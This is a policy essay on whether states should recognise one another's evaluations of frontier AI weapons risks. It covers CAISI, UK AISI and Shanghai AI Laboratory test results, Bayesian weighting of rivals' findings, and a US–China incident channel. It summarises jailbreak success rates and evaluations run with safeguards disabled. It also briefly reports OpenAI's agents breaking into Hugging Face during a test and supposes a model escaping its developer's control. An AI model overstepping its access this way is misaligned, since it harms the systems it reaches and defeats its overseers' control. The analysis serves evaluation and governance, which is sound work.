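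Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, has used the same route. Spain has certified software for Huawei's 5G base stations, even though China isn't a member. Recognition depends on who tested the product, not on who made it. But members don't have to buy what they recognize. Britain has told its phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, because its objections go well beyond whether one version of the software passed a test.

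A partner's evaluator could also test a rival's AI model. If Singapore found that a Chinese open-weight model made users much more capable of carrying out cyberattacks, Japan could recognize Singapore's finding without judging whether Chinese evaluators are honest.

The Common Criteria arrangement, however, covers only products that pass. A product that fails doesn't get a certificate, and no member has to restrict it because a foreign laboratory found a flaw. The manufacturer also wants the certificate and cooperates to get it. The arrangement is therefore good evidence that states will accept clean findings about one another's commercial products, but almost no evidence about whether they will accept adverse findings, which are the hardest part of recognizing AI findings.

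### What a partner risks by not repeating tests

Under limited recognition, a partner gives up some safety by relying on American findings for the tests it does not repeat. Suppose developers release 12 important models a year, and each needs a biological, a chemical, a nuclear and a cyber test, for a total of 48 tests. If the partner repeats all 12 cyber tests and a quarter of the other 36, it runs 21 tests and relies on American findings for the remaining 27.

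If 5% of those 27 cases involve serious uplift, 1.35 cases a year will be dangerous. If the American test misses 10% of these, it will miss about 0.135 a year, or one every seven years. If the partner also ran its own independent test on each case, with the same 10% miss rate, both tests would miss only 0.0135 a year, or one every 74 years.

The partner would have to run 27 more tests a year to get this extra safety. It would catch about 0.12 more dangerous cases a year, or one for every 222 extra tests. If a test cost $500,000, each additional case caught would cost $111 million. That price would be reasonable if each missed case had more than an 11% chance of leading to a billion-dollar disaster.

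The second test is much less useful if the two evaluators make the same mistakes, as allies do when they use each other's questions. The partner will miss every case that the Americans missed for a reason common to both evaluators, and will miss 10% of the Americans' other missed cases by chance.

| Share of American misses with a common cause | Cases a year that slip past both tests | Extra tests per dangerous case caught |
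|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0135 | 222 |
| A quarter | 0.044 | 296 |
| Half | 0.074 | 444 |
| Four-fifths | 0.111 | 1,111 |

A weaker evaluator with its own methods can therefore be more useful than a strong one that copies American methods. If the partner missed 40% of dangerous cases, but its errors were independent of the American ones, both evaluators would miss 0.054 cases a year, compared with 0.074 if the partner were excellent but shared half of the American errors.

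With certified products, a mistake in one evaluation has spread to everyone who relied on it. In 2017, researchers led by a Czech university group announced that a widely used software library on Infineon chips generated weak encryption keys. Germany had certified chips containing the library, and makers of identity cards and other products had relied on such certificates instead of examining the chips again. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

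The partner can reduce its risk without running more tests by choosing carefully which ones to repeat. Its nine tests outside the cyber domain could cover the three most capable models in all three remaining domains. If these nine cases contained half of the hidden dangers, the number missed in the other 27 would fall from 0.135 to 0.09 a year. But a partner that always checked the strongest models would be predictable, so it should choose at least a few at random.

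All these figures depend on invented rates. The 10% miss rate is the most doubtful, because nobody can count the dangerous models that every evaluator has missed. If that rate were 30%, the 27 unrepeated cases would produce about 0.4 misses a year, and the partner would have a much stronger reason to run its own tests.

### How the European Union got Mythos

The partner in the calculation can repeat 21 tests because it has access to the models. In 2026, real partners often had to wait for access. The European Union, for example, waited five months for Mythos.

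Anthropic announced in April that Mythos could outperform people at finding and exploiting security flaws. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access, and Anthropic turned down an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. OpenAI, by contrast, gave the European Commission access to a new model. A Commission spokesperson said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the EU would make sure it got access to Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

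By 1 June, Anthropic had decided to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, its program for giving selected organizations early access to Mythos (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). The United States then imposed export controls, which it lifted on 30 June. On 1 July, the Commission said that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)).

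In September, ENISA was finally testing Mythos 5 alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It had received Astra within about a week of release. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* noted that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had said which configuration of Mythos ENISA had. Without that detail, another country would have trouble using a European finding on Mythos.

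The EU has a legal advantage over other partners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, explains that Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the AI Office demand information from developers, evaluate their models and appoint independent experts to help. These powers are public, unlike the classified American threshold. But RUSI also reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A partner that can punish developers may therefore get less voluntary cooperation from them.

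Outsiders can't tell how much the EU's legal powers helped. The Commission hasn't said whether those powers or the parliamentary pressure influenced Anthropic, which had agreed in principle before the powers took effect. According to The Next Web, the AI Office began enforcement with only 36 people, and it was unclear what would happen if the tests found a serious problem.

### What the G7 offered its members

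Access to American AI models came up at the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June because of the export controls. The six members besides the United States were "quite annoyed and upset" at the different treatment, Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026). Leaders discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use advanced American models. The partners could be countries or companies, and delegates raised the idea mainly with the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

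The scheme was meant to help partners strengthen their cyber defenses. It wouldn't necessarily help an evaluator, who needs a version of the model with weaker safeguards and permission to test it for other weapons risks. A trusted partner country could therefore still have no findings of its own to offer.

Stargardter (2026) reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that President Macron argued that access was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, the heads of the two companies proposed a US-led coalition to set rules for AI at a lunch that produced nothing binding. The G7's *Leaders statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) asked finance ministers and central bankers to study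 the economic effects of frontier AI.

At the end of the summit, Macron announced a more ambitious plan (Macron, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, 2026). Several democracies would build a platform to set common standards and share findings on security risks, and ministers would meet in September to finalize it. That month, Canada's AI minister said he was talking to his counterparts about a new organization for AI safety (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026).

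*G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a report on a Japanese news site, describes the French chair's statement from the online meeting of G7 digital ministers on 20 October. The statement named cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological and radiological capabilities as risks, and called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about them. It recommended using existing bodies, including the evaluators' network, and mentioned a new high-level group only as an option. It did not commit members to accepting one another's findings.

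South Korea and India attended the same meeting, but only for the discussion of child safety. Japan attended for both items and offered to cooperate on risk assessment. Countries that an outsider might put in the same middle tier can thus have very different chances to influence that tier's rules.

### Trusted with minerals but not with models

Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of chips, critical minerals and other materials for AI, has a wider membership. Japan, South Korea and Singapore joined early, and India joined in February 2026. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the EU and several European governments signed up in late June, while still waiting for Mythos. In August the State Department started a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026).

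It isn't inconsistent to trust a country with minerals but not with a hacking tool, so a partner shouldn't assume that cooperation in one field will bring access in another. If the EU wanted model access in return for joining Pax Silica, it should have gotten that in writing before signing. An official from the United Arab Emirates told Axios that trusted partners should help design controls instead of having them imposed.

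CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports that some people claimed Washington had imposed the June controls because Anthropic shared a powerful version of its model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Others disputed this. If it is true, a company in a friendly country helped trigger a ban that affected every other ally.

The rules were no clearer by autumn. American companies were competing to join a "trusted partner" program for early access to new models, but people outside the administration did not know how it worked (The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*). In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear whether the unpublished American framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A partner considering recognition would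 need to know this before deciding how many of its own testers to keep.

### When a partner should test for itself

The partner in the calculation saves 27 tests a year and gets early warnings about models it might not have examined for months. It also has reason to ask for a say in how others test, because it will act on the results. But it can't close its laboratory, because it still needs enough experts to run 21 tests and cover all four domains.

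A country without an evaluator can't carry out spot checks. It could join as Cyprus joined the Common Criteria arrangement, accepting findings without producing any. This is sensible for a small country that would otherwise have no information, provided it understands that joining doesn't protect it from its partners' errors.

A country with important AI developers has more reason to build its own evaluator, because other states will discount its findings about those developers unless they know the evaluator well. Countries should also test for risks that foreigners may overlook. American evaluators have little reason to check whether a model helps someone attack the software that runs India's payment system, or whether its safeguards are weaker in Tamil. A partner also needs its own evaluator if Washington will share its conclusions but not evidence or access.

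A partner state can share this work with others. Suppose Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU each run the 21 tests in the example. If each chooses its nine non-cyber tests separately, they will often repeat the same ones. If each takes a different quarter of the 36 non-cyber tests, they will cover them all. Each could then accept the other three's results and have a second test of every American finding without running any more tests itself. They would need access to the models, and would have to keep their questions reasonably independent and hide from the Americans who was checking what.

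Some partners may prefer to depend less on American models. Quartz reported that while the G7 was discussing access for trusted countries, China's foreign minister proposed an AI cooperation organization open to every country. War on the Rocks argued that each unpredictable interruption of American access risks pushing governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable. Singapore's national AI program already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, according to RUSI.

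Open-weight models solve the problem of access, but not the problem of how to respond to an adverse finding. A developer can withdraw or repair a closed model, but nobody can recall every copy of an open one. A country that switches to open models to escape American control would therefore need good evaluators to find the dangers before adopting the models.

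## Which findings from rivals can be believed

Many of the open-weight models that partner states might adopt come from China, and Chinese institutes publish tests of them. An American ally that recognizes no Chinese findings has not promised to act on those tests, but it still has to decide whether to believe them. Dismissing them all would be foolish. Few people would suspect a trick if Beijing announced that a Chinese company's model could help people make nerve agents, because the announcement would hurt that company, but suspicion would be reasonable if Beijing said the same about an American model.

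### How much a rival's motive matters

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, can illustrate the difference with invented rates. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 models give serious uplift. An honest test that catches 90% of these dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the 800 harmless ones would flag 180 dangerous models and 80 harmless ones. It would miss 20 dangerous models and clear 720 harmless ones.

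The chance that a model is dangerous after a particular finding is the share of dangerous models among all those that received the finding. The honest test clears 740 models, 20 of them dangerous, so the chance after a clean finding is 2.7%. It flags 260, 180 of them dangerous, so the chance after an adverse finding is 69%.

Now suppose a rival runs equally good tests on its own companies' models but reports 70% of its adverse results as clean. It mislabels 126 of the 180 correct warnings and 56 of the 80 false alarms. Its clean findings now cover 922 models, of which 146 are dangerous. A model reported as clean therefore still has a 15.8% chance of being dangerous, only slightly below the 20% estimate before the finding. But of the 78 models the rival still reports as dangerous, 54 (69%) are, the same share as for an honest evaluator.

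With foreign models, the rival has the opposite temptation. Suppose it reports half of its clean results as adverse, to frighten customers away. This adds 10 dangerous models and 360 harmless ones to its adverse findings. Those findings now cover 630 models, 190 of them dangerous, so the chance that a model with an adverse finding is dangerous drops to 30%. The rival still clears 370 models, 10 of them dangerous, so the chance that a cleared model is dangerous stays at 2.7%.

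| Who tests what | Dangerous models among those cleared | Chance after a clean finding | Dangerous models among those flagged | Chance after an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest evaluator, any model | 20 of 740 | 2.7% | 180 of 260 | 69% |
| Rival, its own models | 146 of 922 | 15.8% | 54 of 78 | 69% |
| Rival, foreign models | 10 of 370 | 2.7% | 190 of 630 | 30% |

The rival hides warnings about its own models without regard to whether they were right, so the warnings it does publish are fewer but no less accurate. With honest reporting, the test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, a ratio of nine to one. If the rival hides 70% of those warnings, it reports 27% of dangerous models and 3% of harmless ones, which is still nine to one.

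A government that ignored all findings from its rivals would therefore miss their warnings about their own models and their favorable reports on other countries' models. It could have a standing instruction to send any Chinese warning about a Chinese model to its testers the same day, while still making no commitments to its rivals.

### When these assumptions fail

The rival in the example hides correct warnings and false alarms at the same rate, but real officials would probably read the files before choosing what to hide. If they hid 90% of the correct warnings and only 20% of the false alarms, they would hide about as many results as before, but just 18 of the 82 remaining adverse findings (22%) would be correct. A government might do this on purpose, publishing a few weak warnings to seem candid.

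A government might also exaggerate what its own model can do to make its neighbors fear its hackers. If it reported half of its clean results on domestic models as adverse, a warning about a domestic model would have a 30% chance of being true, the same as a warning about a foreign one.

A rival's report that a foreign model poses no danger is trustworthy only if the rival has nothing to gain by hiding one. An intelligence service that found an American model was excellent at hacking banks might prefer to keep quiet and use the model itself.

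Honesty isn't enough either. An honest evaluator that caught only half of the dangerous models would clear 820 models, 100 of them dangerous, so a cleared model would still have a 12.2% chance of being dangerous. That is nearly as bad as the 15.8% chance when a competent evaluator lies.

A rival might also withhold results instead of lying. Its clean findings would then be as reliable as an honest evaluator's, but most of the dangerous models, 126 of them, would be among the 182 it had tested and not reported on. Outsiders could notice the missing results only if they knew which models the rival had tested. A rival that wanted to be believed could announce each test before running it.

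Nobody knows how often rivals lie or make mistakes, so the percentages are much less reliable than the general advice to ask what a rival would gain if its finding were false.

### What American testers found in Chinese models

A White House plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 public and private benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

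Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". An official in Jakarta could reasonably wonder whether a department that promotes American exports chose the tests with that conclusion in mind.

The later reports give some reassurance. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that it solved 40% of the tasks in a public hacking benchmark, against 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. But CAISI also reported that Kimi beat GPT-5 on one of two math tests, 93.1% to 91.8%.

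DeepSeek released V4 Pro in spring 2026. According to DeepSeek, it was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results and included private questions that were unlikely to be in the model's training data. CAISI estimated that the model could solve 32% of the difficult hacking challenges in its tests, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI's evaluation does not appear to be pure propaganda, because CAISI also acknowledged that DeepSeek's model was cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

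Britain's AISI estimated that the same model was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, which is a partial check on CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag. CAISI's estimate covers five subjects, including mathematics, so both estimates could be right.

In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In the first, the model had to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The second test simulated a break-in to a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step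 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its 10 attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

The simulated network had no defenders and had a path deliberately built in for attackers. The testers had also turned off the safeguards on the American models to measure the models' full abilities.

These American reports only partly fit the calculation, which assumes that a state exaggerates the danger of foreign models. An official who wants to boast that "American AI dominates", as Lutnick did, has a reason to understate how well Chinese models can hack. A low hacking score may hurt DeepSeek's sales, but it is close to a clean finding on weapons risk. Allies should therefore check CAISI's low scores at least as carefully as its complaints about weak safeguards, because defenders who underestimate Kimi K3 will be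 unprepared for it. None of the headline results measures how much a model helps with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

### What Chinese testers found in American models

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has published the most detailed Chinese tests of American models. It places models in a green zone for routine use, a yellow zone that requires stronger safeguards, or a red zone in which developers should stop. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of nine American models, eight Chinese ones and a French one. None reached the red zone, and none reached the yellow zone for hacking. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone.

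In one biology test, models had to find a deliberate mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail. OpenAI's o4-mini found 45.1% of the mistakes, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 found 44.6%, human experts found 38.4%, and DeepSeek's R1 found 20.9%. Another test used 600 infectious-disease prompts that a model should refuse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 95.6% when it reasoned before answering, while DeepSeek-V3 refused only 12.8%. Eight of the nine American models refused more often than any of the Chinese models.

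Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updated the laboratory's work with 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They made the hacking tests harder and found that models solved easy and medium challenges quickly but failed those that needed long planning. They did not repeat the biology and chemistry tests, although the first round had left those risks unresolved.

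Concordia AI, which studies AI safety in China, tracks models from 15 developers worldwide. In its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk scores in three weapons-related areas (hacking, biology and chemistry) and in loss of control. The scores of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen rose and then fell in the weapons-related areas, while Tencent's Hunyuan had steeply rising scores in biology. GPT and Claude were also the only families that always scored above 80 in a test of 31 jailbreaking methods.

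Chinese testers have criticized Chinese models and given two leading American families fairly good marks. By this calculation, these are the findings from a rival that most deserve belief. But neither Shanghai AI Laboratory nor Concordia AI was issuing a finding on behalf of the Chinese government, which might be less candid. They also presumably tested the closed American models with their public safeguards on. A model that refuses 95.6% of dangerous prompts can still be dangerous if someone gets past the refusals, so a high refusal score is much weaker evidence of safety than a clean finding from an evaluator that tested the model without safeguards.

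Both sides tested the same version of DeepSeek's R1, released in May 2025, which allows a direct comparison.

| Test | Tester | DeepSeek R1-0528 | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests answered under a jailbreak | CAISI | 94% | 8% |
| Hazardous biology prompts refused | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 50.4% | 95.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 56.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Hacking tasks solved, Cybench | CAISI | 35.5% | 73.5% (GPT-5), 46.9% (Claude Opus 4) |
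| Success rate in simulated attacks, PACEbench | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 13.3% | 41.7% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 16.7% (GPT-4o) |

The two sides agree that the best American models were better at hacking and better guarded. They disagree on how large the gaps were, and we can't determine that from these figures because the tests and the American models differ. GPT-4o was barely ahead of R1 in the Shanghai tests, so CAISI's figure of 94% against 8% may make American models in general look better than they are.

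CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory both ran some of their tests on AISI's Inspect platform. This makes their methods easier to compare, though a flaw in Inspect could mislead both.

On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones. China called this "groundless", according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The dispute is about copying, not test scores, but it makes it awkward for either government to cite the other's evaluators with approval.

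### Checking a finding without trusting its author

If a government can repeat a rival's test, it doesn't have to guess at the rival's motives. It can do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

CAISI's work on DeepSeek V4 shows how to test a rival's model. CAISI ran the weights on rented American cloud servers, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. It first reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on a public science test. If that had failed, nobody could have told whether DeepSeek had inflated the score or CAISI had set up the model badly. Because the score was reproduced, the lower scores on CAISI's other tests were useful evidence about the model.

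A government could check a rival's weapons-risk finding by confirming that it has the same model file as the rival's evaluators, repeating one of their harmless tests, and then asking its own questions. If the rival reported finding no risk, the government would have to repeat the whole search to confirm it. It should also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, as an attacker would.

Suppose China warns that an American open-weight model is dangerous. By the earlier figures, there is then a 30% chance that it is. Japan runs its own honest test, with errors unrelated to China's. If the test flags the model too, the chance rises to about 80%, and if it clears the model, the chance falls to about 5%. The Chinese warning is useful because it helps Japan choose which model to test. A clean Chinese finding on a Chinese model would help much less. If Japan's own test cleared the model, the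 chance of danger would be 2.7% without the Chinese finding and 2.0% with it.

Governments are also less likely to lie when others can check their findings. A government that cleared a dangerous open-weight model could expect foreign laboratories to embarrass it within weeks.

Checking still takes money and time. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and few small countries have the hardware to run it. The British and American institutes first tested it before its weights were public, and could run only some of their tests because of how it was hosted. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. UK AISI had said it would then test the model on the same basis as other open-weight models.

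China gains much less from this kind of checking than the United States does. In the Shanghai laboratory's 2026 update, six of the eight Chinese models had open weights, but only one of the five American models did. American evaluators can therefore examine most leading Chinese models without asking anyone. Chinese evaluators can use Claude or GPT only as customers, if at all, and cannot turn off the safeguards. If CAISI cleared Mythos, Beijing would have to rely on a rival's finding about that rival's own model. According to the calculation, a clean finding carries the least weight in that situation.

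### Why rivals find tests harder to share than verification

Rivals could check each other's closed models only by cooperating. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of safety work, using the United States and China as its main example. The areas are verification (ways of confirming a claim about an AI system), shared protocols such as safety frameworks and definitions of an incident, infrastructure such as testing software, and evaluations. It assesses whether cooperation in each area could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. It concludes that verification and protocols are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations.

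A verifier confirms something the other side has already claimed, while an evaluator tries to discover something new. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries allowed foreign surveillance flights over their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each knew roughly what the other would see. Evaluators can't offer that assurance, because they are looking for abilities that nobody has noticed.

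Evaluators' methods are also useful to developers. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers to many questions, and the same instruction later became part of how some reasoning models work. If CAISI taught Chinese evaluators its best ways of drawing out a model's abilities, Chinese companies might use them to build stronger models. A precise test for a dangerous skill also lets anyone who wants that skill measure their progress towards it. Joint testing may require each side to give the other access to its systems, and either side could use that access to plant something harmful.

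Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could still work together on evaluations of less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model gives false or biased answers, and on research into how reliable tests are. They also point to early work on testing environments that keep the questions private. For weapons risks, though, their reasoning supports keeping the detailed tests separate.

Inspectors who verify how many chips a data center holds may also learn how its security works, and a country that helps design a verification tool could build in a secret way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing these tools in the open and paying people to find flaws in them.

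A verifiable audit would make a rival's findings more believable by letting outsiders confirm that a reported result is accurate. If China and the United States developed a method for such audits together, Beijing could show, without handing over the model, that a specific Chinese model had produced a given score on a given test. That would rule out the simplest lie, reporting an adverse result as a clean one. It wouldn't show that the test was hard enough or that Beijing had published every result.

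Enemies have cooperated on safety before. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Weapons-risk tests are harder to share this way, because explaining why a test is good would usually mean revealing the dangerous step it measures.

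### The US–China incident channel

The 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing have been about AI incidents, not tests. In Beijing in May, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but didn't formalize it. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed, and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He didn't explain how the system would work.

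Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. But by the next day, both governments had said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

The US and Chinese statements use nearly identical wording. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes the White House as announcing a "communication channel for SI incidents", where SI is short for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council as writing "AI incidents". The quoted passages don't define an incident, and they don't mention sharing test results or accepting each other's conclusions.

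Even so, a channel like this suits the most believable reports from a rival, which are the ones that embarrass it. A Chinese official might use it to report that a Chinese model had escaped its developer's control or had started attacking foreign hospitals. The main motive for a false report would be to cause panic or mislead American investigators. Washington should probably warn its hospitals before asking for proof, since the precautions would take little effort and an attack could spread within hours.

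The channel would be of little use for findings that a model is safe. If Beijing reported that a new Chinese model was safe, Washington would be back at 15.8%.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the proposed mechanism required the two countries to accept that they shared vulnerabilities, but not to establish strategic trust first. He thought it would need named contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents. These would matter most in the first hours of a crisis, when one government might mistake an accident for an attack.

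There are good reasons to doubt the new system. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, asked whether the two sides would use the new system, and Lim and Kok noted that it had no role for companies. That is a serious omission, because a developer will often be the first to know that its model has misbehaved. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and a government that waited for its own agencies to notice such an event would learn of it late.

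The channel could carry weapons-risk findings if the two governments agreed on a short format. A message might give the model's name and version, the domain, whether the evidence came from a test or an incident, and what the sender had already done about it. It would leave out the questions, the transcripts and any working method of attack. Each government could promise to acknowledge a warning within a day and to run its own test if it had access to the model. Both would find it easier to promise this than to recognize each other's findings.

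### What outsiders can say about Russia

Outsiders have much less evidence about Russia than about China. None of the tests described above comes from a Russian evaluator, and neither CAISI nor the Shanghai laboratory included a Russian model. Russia isn't in the international network, and the World Internet Conference didn't grade it. Russia has weapons experts, because it inherited the Soviet Union's nuclear, chemical and biological programs, but that doesn't show that any of them can test an AI model well. Without a blind trial or a body of published results, other governments have no basis for assuming a 90% detection rate.

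Moscow's record on biological weapons does, however, fit the motives assumed in the calculation. After anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials falsely cleared their own program by blaming contaminated meat. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. His admission was believable partly because it was so damaging, and outside scientists later supported it by showing that the victims had been downwind of a military laboratory. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine and asked the UN Security Council to investigate, but only China voted with it.

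These cases are too few to calculate a rate from, and they concern a state's weapons programs, not a company's software. But they suggest how to treat a Russian AI finding. If Moscow warned that a Russian model could help people grow anthrax, other governments should take precautions and test the model if they could get it. If Moscow made the same claim about Claude, they should ask for the evidence first.

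## Whether an inner group draws outsiders in or drives them away

Russia, or a partner tired of waiting for a higher tier, can improve its evaluators and apply again, ignore the tiered scheme, or help set up another one. People who think tiers would steady an international regime expect outsiders to improve and apply. Theory supports that expectation only under certain conditions, and the record of export-control groups, which have admitted and refused states for decades, is mixed.

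### The case for starting small

A regime that admits everyone at the start tends to settle for whatever its most reluctant members will accept. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that admitting states in sequence can avoid much of this problem. The regime begins with the states that want the most cooperation and admits others once they are willing to accept the existing commitments.

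An invented example shows how voting rules can produce this result. Five states must decide how many weeks of testing a clean finding requires. They prefer 10, 9, 6, 3 and 2 weeks, and any change needs the votes of four-fifths of the members. If all five start together with no requirement, four will vote for three weeks but only three will vote for more, so the requirement is set at three weeks. If the two states that want the most testing start alone, they agree on nine weeks, and the others join one at a time on those terms. Once all five are members, three would like a lower figure, but they need a fourth vote, so the requirement stays at nine weeks.

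The European Union grew in roughly this way, from six founders to 27 members, with newcomers adopting the existing body of law. The approach works only if outsiders have a clear way to join, which the middle group under the AI Diffusion Rule didn't have, and want to join badly enough. In the example, the last two states have to do at least three times as much testing as they would like, so they will agree only if membership is very valuable or staying out would do them serious harm.

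In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how large a penalty on outsiders it would take to get countries to join a climate agreement. He modeled a group of countries that agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and put a uniform tariff on imports from everyone else. Each of the model's 15 regions joins only if it is better off inside. Nordhaus tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no lasting club formed, because each region preferred to let others pay for cutting emissions. A tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in nearly every region at $25 a ton, but even a 10% tariff couldn't keep them all in at $100 a ton.

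The more a club demands of its members, the more it must penalize outsiders to get them to join. In a recognition scheme, the natural penalty would be commercial. A developer from a member country could use one test to enter several markets, while a developer from outside would have to be tested in each. Withholding warnings from outsiders would be a foolish penalty, because if members kept quiet about a model that helps people grow pathogens, an outbreak that began in an outside country could soon reach their own.

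In Nordhaus's model, regions either join the club or stay out. There is no second club to join, and he assumes that regions don't retaliate against the tariff.

### Outsiders can build their own group

*Contested Multilateralism* (2014), by the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, describes how dissatisfied states challenge an international institution by moving an issue to an existing body that suits them better or by creating a competitor. They are likely to do this when they can't get the original institution to change and have a credible alternative. Germany, for example, thought the International Energy Agency neglected renewable energy, and in 2009 it led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency.

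Germany was already a member of the agency it was challenging, so even a member state can build a rival. An inner group that admitted everyone could still provoke one if enough members disliked its rules. But exclusion gives a state a grievance and prevents it from changing the rules from inside. A rival isn't always harmful; the two energy agencies, for example, later agreed to cooperate.

### The outsider's calculation

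An outsider's choice can be written as an inequality. Let G be the yearly gain from recognized findings, C the cost of meeting the group's criteria, D the cost of disclosing evidence, and R the value of what a rival group offers. If the state can belong to only one group, it should join the inner group when

G > C + D + R

Elmora, an invented partner state, would avoid repeating 27 tests a year by joining. At $500,000 each, as in the earlier partner example, that saves $13.5 million. Getting new models into use sooner is worth another $10 million, so G is $23.5 million. A laboratory that meets the criteria costs $12 million a year, and disclosing test records costs $5 million, mainly because of the risk of leaks. With no rival group, Elmora is $6.5 million better off inside the group.

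Then a rival group offers Elmora training and computing power worth $9 million a year and doesn't ask it to run a laboratory.

| Situation (figures in $ million a year) | G | C | D | R | Balance | Elmora joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival group | 23.5 | 12 | 5 | 0 | +6.5 | Inner group |
| Rival group, Elmora must choose | 23.5 | 12 | 5 | 9 | −2.5 | Rival group |
| Rival group, Elmora may join both | 23.5 | 12 | 5 | 0 (nothing given up) | +6.5 | Both |
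| Must choose, and the inner group's penalty costs outsiders 3 | 26.5 | 12 | 5 | 9 | +0.5 | Inner group |
| Must choose, and the inner group pays 3 towards the laboratory | 23.5 | 9 | 5 | 9 | +0.5 | Inner group |

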